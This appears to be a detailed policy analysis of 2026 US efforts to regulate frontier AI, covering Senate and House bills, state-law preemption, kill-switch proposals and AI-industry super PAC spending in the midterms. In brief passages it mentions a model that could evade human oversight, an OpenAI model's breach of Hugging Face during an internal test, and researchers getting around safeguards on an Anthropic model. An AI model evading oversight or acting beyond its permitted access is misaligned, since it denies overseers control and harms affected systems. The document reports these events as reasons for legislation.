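Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) criticised the framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. A strong federal standard that replaced state laws might therefore satisfy them both on preemption, although supporters of light regulation would probably object to the standard itself.

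| Proposal | Who would test models | Main duty on developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block a release, subject to court challenge |
| Warner's September bill | AI Safety Board would get access | Give access 45 days before release and follow safety standards | Standards with legal force |
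| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Take part in the testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
| Cantwell framework | Government and independent experts | Pass an independent audit before release | Not settled; possibly civil or criminal penalties |

### The lame-duck session

Schatz said in September that the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. Cruz also named that session as the next chance for a markup. By early December it had produced no frontier AI law.

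The election result gave Democrats a reason to wait. In the lame-duck session, a bill still needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, and Cruz still controlled the committee. From January, Democrats will hold 56 seats and need four Republican votes, and Cantwell is in line to chair the committee. A Democrat who disliked the draft's preemption clause could expect better terms in a few weeks. Republicans who wanted preemption had reason to settle quickly, but they had little leverage over Democrats.

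### Why the talks failed

Trump's opposition is the most obvious explanation. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" on September 14, and few Republicans would want to vote for a bill that offended their president and might end in a veto. But his posts did not end the talks. Thune and Cruz were both still working on the bill the next day, and Tillis openly rejected the word "hoax". The White House accord cannot explain the standstill by itself either, because Everett and Gold published their report early on September 29, before Trump's lunch with the companies. (The meeting was no surprise, however. House Speaker Mike Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders.)

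Trump's position probably did more to limit what Republicans could offer. He wanted preemption and opposed binding rules, so he was most likely to sign a bill that took a lot of power from the states and gave only a little to the federal government, which was close to the opposite of what Democrats wanted.

The election calendar kept the Senate from voting in September, but it does not explain why three senators could not agree on a text after months of work on the subject. Cruz himself blamed the lack of agreement, and the lame-duck session should have helped if time had been the main obstacle.

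Preemption was a serious obstacle, but it was hard to separate from the argument over federal power. Cantwell's objection was conditional, so at least some Democrats might have given up state laws, including those already in force in California, in return for a strong national standard. The negotiators could not offer them that trade while they still disagreed about who would test the models and how easily the government could block one.

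The disagreement over federal power therefore looks like the most important immediate cause. The senators' public actions also fit this explanation. Cruz objected to Warner's board partly because it would have too much authority, while Cantwell responded to the standstill with a plan for mandatory audits. But the negotiators never published their draft, and politicians prefer to explain a failure as a matter of principle, so fear of Trump may have mattered more than any Republican admitted.

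## House bills and the Democratic Congress of 2027

In 2026, House members published far more detail about their plans than the Senate negotiators did. The most developed proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a draft in June and introduced a narrower bill in July. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed changes that would let states keep stricter laws.

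### The June draft

Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing two days earlier. In their Bloomberg Government opinion article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan called the order an important step but argued that Congress should write a clear national framework.

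The draft applied most of its duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as California's law does. These companies would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally could evade human oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also lists incident reports to federal and state regulators, protection for whistleblowers, and third-party audits, which California and New York had both dropped from their bills to get them signed.

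In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. It said Congress would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards, but state legislatures could not have responded to a new kind of accident with a stricter rule.

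### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill places heavier duties on companies that spend more on AI. A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, measured over 36 months.

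| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
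| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The spending test would cover companies that invest heavily before they earn much. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would count as large under this bill but not under California's law.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks, within 180 days. Those minimum requirements would fix a major weakness in the state laws, which let a company reduce its legal exposure by promising less. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

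The largest developers would each hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would decide whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard is vague enough that two competent verifiers could disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass casualties. Because each company would choose its own verifier, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

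A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The government could therefore stop a model before defending its decision, a question the Senate draft left open.

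The July bill also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Its summary counts a loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring that anyone be hurt, so an event like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably qualify. Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought a September markup and new language on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

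The sponsors narrowed preemption but made it permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their laws on children's safety, government purchases and the use of AI. Despite the word "new," Trahan's summary names three existing frontier laws as the clause's targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause would also rule out California's proposed Assure Act, which would put outside auditors inside AI companies.

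### The federal floor

Trahan's November revision would reverse that part of the bill. It would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal standard and preempt weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The revision also adds civil penalties, an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. These orders normally make a company fix a violation, so they would give regulators a middle option between fining a developer and suspending its model. Trahan published a summary but had not released the bill text by the end of November.

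It may be hard to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal law. New York's law lets a state office write further rules but doesn't require outside audits. A judge could compare it with the federal law as a whole or one provision at a time. If judges compared provisions, developers might have to follow the federal law plus the strictest parts of several state laws, instead of the single framework Obernolte and Trahan originally promised.

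On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said the bill would have outsiders check developers' work and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A frontier AI bill in her state had failed earlier in the year after the White House opposed it.

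The SAFE AI Act is less developed than the FRONTIER Act. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on the text. The usefulness of the emergency power will depend on the details, since the outline includes both strong government oversight and due process for companies.

The election probably encouraged Trahan to change her position on preemption. In June she needed Republican committee chairs to advance her bill, but she will no longer need them from January. Advocacy groups had also been pressing her for months, and one had run advertisements in her home state, so she might have changed her position anyway.

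### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. Their AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million.

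The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test could leave a serious gap, because a model that has just gone on sale has no earnings from the year before. The law might not cover it during the months when people know least about it, unless regulators treated it as a new version of an older system.

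The bill might not apply to the accident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The federal government had already forced a company to take models offline that summer, though not through a shutdown power. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month,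 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls are a poor substitute for a kill switch, because a company that could verify nationality could keep selling the same model to Americans.

Two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Lieu and Moran bill. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would decide to shut a system down, what they would shut off, and when they would be justified. Congress would have to settle who decides, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, while the Lieu and Moran bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security.

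### Trading preemption for a federal standard

AI safety advocates and their allies disagree about whether to accept preemption in return for federal rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake". His group ran the Massachusetts advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

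In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption clause.

The July bill won over some sceptics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group focused on technology, endorsed it because the narrower preemption clause left states in charge of privacy, consumer protection and children's safety, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Alliance for a Better Future, another advocacy group, praised its "targeted, risk-based approach" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases.

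ARI still objected. Carson argued that the private market for checking developers would take years to set up, while preemption would take effect immediately. He also warned that judges might apply the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers, and that preemption would never expire.

The case for the trade is that the July bill offered more than any state had achieved. Its emergency orders would apply nationwide, and a company that ignored one for a day could owe ten times California's maximum penalty for a violation. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, preferred its uniform standards to separate rules in fifty states and warned that the chance to get AI policy right was disappearing.

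Carson's point about timing is the best argument against it. Trump opposes binding rules, and his appointees would write the regulations and license the verifiers. If they moved slowly, developers would be free of the state duties long before the federal ones had much effect. Congress could reduce this risk by delaying preemption until the first verifiers had started work. A delay would not answer the other objection, that a permanent ceiling stops states from acting on dangers Congress did not foresee.

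Trahan's federal floor removes both problems, but it also removes most of the benefit to developers, who would have to follow stricter state laws as well as the federal one. Some companies might still support a floor if they expected most states to copy the federal standard, but Republicans who joined the talks to get preemption would have much less reason to vote for the result.

Lieu has tried to leave room for both federal preemption and state regulation. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he was rejecting any bill that stopped states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard, though he still asked the industry whether it would rather deal with one government or with fifty.

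### What Democrats plan for January

Democratic control will put some of these sponsors in stronger positions. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, the fourth-ranking job in their leadership. He wants to pass the kill switch bill in the lame-duck session and is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, with its own federal floor. Another House Democrat published draft legislation in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

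Some Republicans are interested too. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19 (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Moran and Beyer lead it with California Democrat George Whitesides. The caucus is a voluntary group and cannot send bills to the House floor. It plans to hold briefings with developers and independent experts and help members who don't sit on the relevant committees contribute to AI bills. This could matter later, because members who have never studied the subject tend to follow their party's leaders when they vote.

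Senators are arguing over a select committee on AI, a panel the Senate would create specifically for that subject. It could bring together work now split among several committees. It could only investigate unless the Senate let it send bills to the floor, but giving it that authority would take power from the chairs of existing committees, probably including Maria Cantwell. A long fight over jurisdiction would use up months that Democrats need for legislation.

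Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, has called for a pause. This goes well beyond the House bills, which would let companies keep building frontier models unless a particular model seemed dangerous. His position could help the sponsors of those bills by making audits look moderate, but it also makes it easier for opponents to portray any regulation as the first step towards a ban.

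### How many Republicans a bill needs

The three undecided House races could raise the Democrats' total from 259 to 262. The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat breaks with the party.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259–262 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
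| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 |

Winning over four Republican senators is a realistic target. Josh Hawley has sponsored legislation for mandatory testing, John Kennedy wants to require kill switches, and John Thune and Ted Cruz spent months negotiating a duty of care. But these four want different things, and Cruz blocked Warner's bill in September. A bill would also need one more Republican for each Democrat who opposed it.

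Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and about one in six House Republicans. The seven Republicans in the new caucus and the four Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, including Obernolte and Maloy, make at most 11 House members. Even if all of them returned in January and defied Trump, supporters would need at least 17 more Republicans. Voting to override is also a bigger step than sponsoring a bill, because it means openly opposing the president after he has rejected the bill.

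### What the veto does to a bill

Many incentives favor a light bill. A bill with 60 votes in the Senate but fewer than 67 needs Trump's signature, so he can reject anything stricter than he likes. He is most likely to accept a law that requires disclosure, relies on private auditors and overrides state laws. Democrats would then have to choose between that law and none. Smith notes that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms, which may have made Trump more cautious. If he blames the prospect of regulation for the fall, he will have another reason to resist it.

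But Trump needs the Democrats too. After January they can keep any preemption bill off the floor of either chamber, and in the meantime California and New York can pass stricter laws. To get relief from those laws, developers will have to persuade Trump to accept federal duties that Democrats consider strong enough. His accord with the companies already mentions writing its steps into law. Democrats therefore have some power to make the bill stricter, if they are willing to end up with no bill.

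A clause preempting state laws is a bigger problem than weak requirements. A weak federal law that left stricter state laws in place would still be an improvement, and a later Congress could strengthen it. But Trump is more likely to sign a weak law that permanently blocks state action.

Trahan argues for acting before 2028. A more sympathetic president could not take office until January 2029. If that president signed a bill in March, the Commerce Department would have until about September to write the main rules under the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, and only then could it begin licensing verifiers. By then, developers would have gone almost three more years without federal duties, and the Democrats might have lost a chamber. The harm from waiting depends on how fast AI improves, but the incidents of 2026 are a good reason not to assume that Congress can safely wait three years.

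### Must-pass bills

Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence authorisation. The current defence bill contains provisions on exporting AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run models.

Chip export controls fit well in a defence bill because members can present them as a matter of national security, and many Republicans who dislike regulating American AI companies are happy to restrict what China can buy. The controls are also binding, since a company that breaks them can be fined and its employees can go to prison. But they regulate who receives the hardware, so an American developer could comply with every chip rule while training a dangerous model in the United States. Passing them would show that Congress can attach AI rules to a defence bill, but it might still refuse to attach an audit requirement.

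Congress can also drop a provision late in the process. The House and Senate usually pass different versions of the defence bill, and the senior members who negotiate the final text often remove anything that might lose votes. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, but the negotiators left it out. Republican leaders also failed that year to use the bill to override state AI laws.

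Vetoing a defence bill is risky for a president. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, with many Republicans voting against their own president. But those Republicans were defending military pay and weapons programmes, and would have been much less likely to override a veto of a separate technology bill.

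In 2027 Democrats will lead the armed services committees in both chambers, which write the defence bill. They could include emergency powers over frontier models or a testing programme at the National Laboratories, both of which plausibly relate to national security. Trump would still bargain over the text, and Republican votes would still matter in the Senate. The defence bill usually becomes law in December, so even if this worked, the rules would probably not exist until then.

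## AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry and AI safety advocates both tried to influence who was elected to Congress in 2026. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to November 6. Groups that wanted stricter regulation spent $44.4 million of this and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million, although the industry started with far more money.

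### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Brockman, one of its main donors, called this position "AI centrism" and said most developers should face "minimal additional regulatory burden", as quoted in Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*.

The group copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour stricter rules, and giving to allies in both parties. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, which could discourage other politicians from supporting stricter rules.

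Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its central organisation, the nonprofit Public First Action, does not have to name its donors and is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its donations to the nonprofit and barred it from spending them on elections. That condition has limited effect, because a group that receives money for public education can save its unrestricted donations for campaigns.

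| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, to the nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Aim | One light national framework in place of state laws | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |
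| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Each network has separate arms, so it can tell each party's voters what they want to hear. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another AI super PAC ad called Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with this help owes the donors a favour but has not persuaded any voters about AI.

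Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent mostly on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance draws support from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and it opposed candidates whom Leading the Future backed. Rob Flaherty, a former Kamala Harris campaign official, helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage classifies both groups as populist because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself.

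### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the state's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's June 23 primary effectively decided the seat. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* suggests that the group saw him as an example of a Democratic message on AI that it wanted to keep from spreading.

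The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million attacking him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, slightly more than Sledge's total implies. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that his side spent $19 million, including money from other pro-safety groups.

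Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

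Leading the Future therefore helped defeat Bores but not his policy. Its attacks may even have helped him for a while. Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before the vote, that they had increased his support. That is plausible, since $8 million of hostile advertising from technology investors gave a little-known state legislator national attention. But nobody can say how Bores would have done without either side's money, and he lost even though his defenders outspent his attackers by about two to one.

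Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help. A state legislator considering a frontier bill could learn from New York that both expectations were correct, so the industry's threat is much weaker than when only one side had money.

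### The general election

After June, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election and chose mostly safe seats, Stan reports. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records.

One explanation for the retreat is the public's growing dislike of data centres, and another is trouble with donors. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and the investor Ron Conway reportedly regretted donating. Leading the Future also drifted from its original purpose, spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who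 co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

The largest bet on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The table gives the general election results that Gage highlights for each network.

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
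| Leading the Future's Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | – |
| Leading the Future's Republicans | – | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |
| Public First's Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | – |
| Public First's Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |

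Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 candidates. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network backed the Democrat, who won, and the safety network backed the Republican. This is a small selection of races, but it gives little reason to think that either network's money decided them.

Wiener's victory matters because he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now be able to write federal bills. Public First gave $3 million in October alone to a super PAC supporting him.

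### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake told a cryptocurrency newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, checked this figure by separating races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite from competitive ones.

Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%). Their overall win rate, 84 of 92 races or 91%, is close to Fairshake's own figure but mostly reflects its choice of races. The group could have raised this rate further by writing small cheques to more candidates who were certain to win. Its record is much worse when measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

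White sees the same pattern in AI money, with the candidates it supported winning races they were already sure to win and losing most of the close ones. Leading the Future had supported more than 40 candidates by October. If its only losses had been the three Republicans in the table, it could have advertised a success rate above 90% despite losing nearly every competitive race it entered. It had already claimed victory after primaries in Texas and North Carolina, a claim Transformer thought would impress mainly people who did not follow politics there.

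On the other side, all six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so supporters who present this as 11 out of 11 would be counting his defeat twice. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. A swing towards Democrats could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and many things besides the groups' opposition could have decided his race.

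Money spent on safe seats may still be useful. Sledge suggests in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be to gain "a few friends in Congress", who can help stop a bill as well as pass one. The filibuster makes that a sensible investment, but whether it worked will have to be judged by how these members vote in 2027 rather than by election results.

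### What voters were deciding

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects and asked about them directly, which tends to make an issue look important. Rogelberg reported in June that when Blue Rose Research compared 39 issues earlier in the year, AI had risen faster than any other but ranked only 29th. The summer's hacking incidents came after that comparison, so both findings may have been accurate at the time.

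Data centres provide the clearest evidence of how people voted. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where no party label or candidate's personality affected the choice. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Brown returned to the Senate by beating Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers".

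These candidates also ran against an unpopular administration. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who lists high prices, the conflict with Iran, corruption and Trump's support for the AI industry among the reasons voters punished Republicans. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI mattered partly because it fed anxiety about the economy and a feeling that the government served the wealthy.

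The election is therefore good evidence that politicians can attack the AI industry without losing votes, but much weaker evidence that voters support any particular rule on frontier models. Even blocking a data centre does not make a model safer, since the developer can train it elsewhere. But politicians act on what they think voters want, and Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation, which would have been surprising two years earlier.

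### Should AI safety advocates spend on elections?

Advocates who favour spending usually cite deterrence first. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money influenced the positions of most candidates. A threat to spend $8 million against a candidate works best if nobody will come to the candidate's defence. On this view, Public First needed only to show that Bores would have support, even if he lost.

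Donations can also bring access, because a legislator is more likely to meet with people who helped in a difficult primary and to read their drafts. Super PAC money is poorly suited to this because the candidate cannot control it. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* points to direct donations, which campaigns can spend as they like, from employees of Anthropic and other AI organisations. The law caps the size of these donations, so a cause needs many willing donors, and AI safety has an unusual number who are well paid.

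But electoral spending carries a serious risk of retaliation. Kovacevich thinks that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. If he is right, Anthropic's political activity drew its opponents into politics, and electoral spending could provoke a larger response. Trump's allies have also begun a campaign against Anthropic and against safety advocates connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They would probably have attacked anyway, since Anthropic had been fighting the administration's policies for months, but large donations make it easier to describe advocates as a rich special interest.

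AI safety groups also risk becoming attached to one party. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were at odds with most Americans and urged Democrats to take up the issue "boldly". That may be good electoral advice, but as Leading the Future pointed out in its own defence, a bill in 2027 will still need Republican votes in the Senate. Public First tried to avoid the problem by funding both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Some Democrats also warn that opposing members of their party, as Guardrails did with Gomez, could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

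The hardest objection to answer is that the money comes from companies and investors with a stake in the rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors who have given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher 2026) warns against letting companies that want to shape regulation fund politicians and safety initiatives. Anthropic may sincerely support audits and disclosure, but it also has a commercial interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. Advocates who depend on its money would find it hard to push for anything that threatened its business, such as a long pause in frontier development.

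Another approach is to make accepting the industry's money a political liability. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign backed by more than 50 grassroots organisations, asks politicians to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's support. This costs far less than matching the industry's spending, and Sam Altman's comment in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working suggests that the industry felt the pressure. But voters may not distinguish between two networks funded by rival AI companies. If all AI money becomes a liability, Public First will suffer too.

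Electoral spending seems most useful to advocates when it protects a legislator who has already taken a risk, as Bores had. Spending to help one candidate beat another in November is harder to justify, because party loyalty and national events affect the result far more than a super PAC's messages do, and because it antagonizes the other candidate's party. The 2026 results fit this view but cannot prove it, because deterrence is valuable mostly for the attacks it prevents, and those can't be observed.

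### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future says it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort", and it still has just over $20 million. Carson said of Public First, "We showed our might". Guardrails Alliance intends to keep working to make AI money a political liability. None of the three groups has said how much it will spend in 2028 or on whom.

Hashim predicted in October that Leading the Future and its remaining donors would return with a "much more partisan" plan. One reason to do so is that Democrats have learned to campaign against AI money, so the network's gifts to them may do more harm than good. Another is that a Republican presidential candidate who promised light regulation could benefit from the money. Concentrating the industry's money on Republicans would make them harder for safety advocates to win over.

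## The effort to win over conservatives

AI safety advocates were courting Republicans well before super PACs took up the issue. The work became urgent when the 2024 election gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers of Congress, because few advocates had ties to the party. AE Studio, a technology company that researches AI alignment, had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists earlier that year and found that fewer than 2% called themselves conservative.

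Several people responded with advice on how to gain Republican support. Many of their claims about what Republicans believed and how they would behave in office can now be checked against two years of events. Most of these advisers did not expect or ask for binding regulation, so their strategy could succeed and still leave frontier developers with no new legal duties.

### Ball's argument about the two parties

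Soon after the election, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Republicans were "far better positioned" than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Ball, a policy analyst, later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan.

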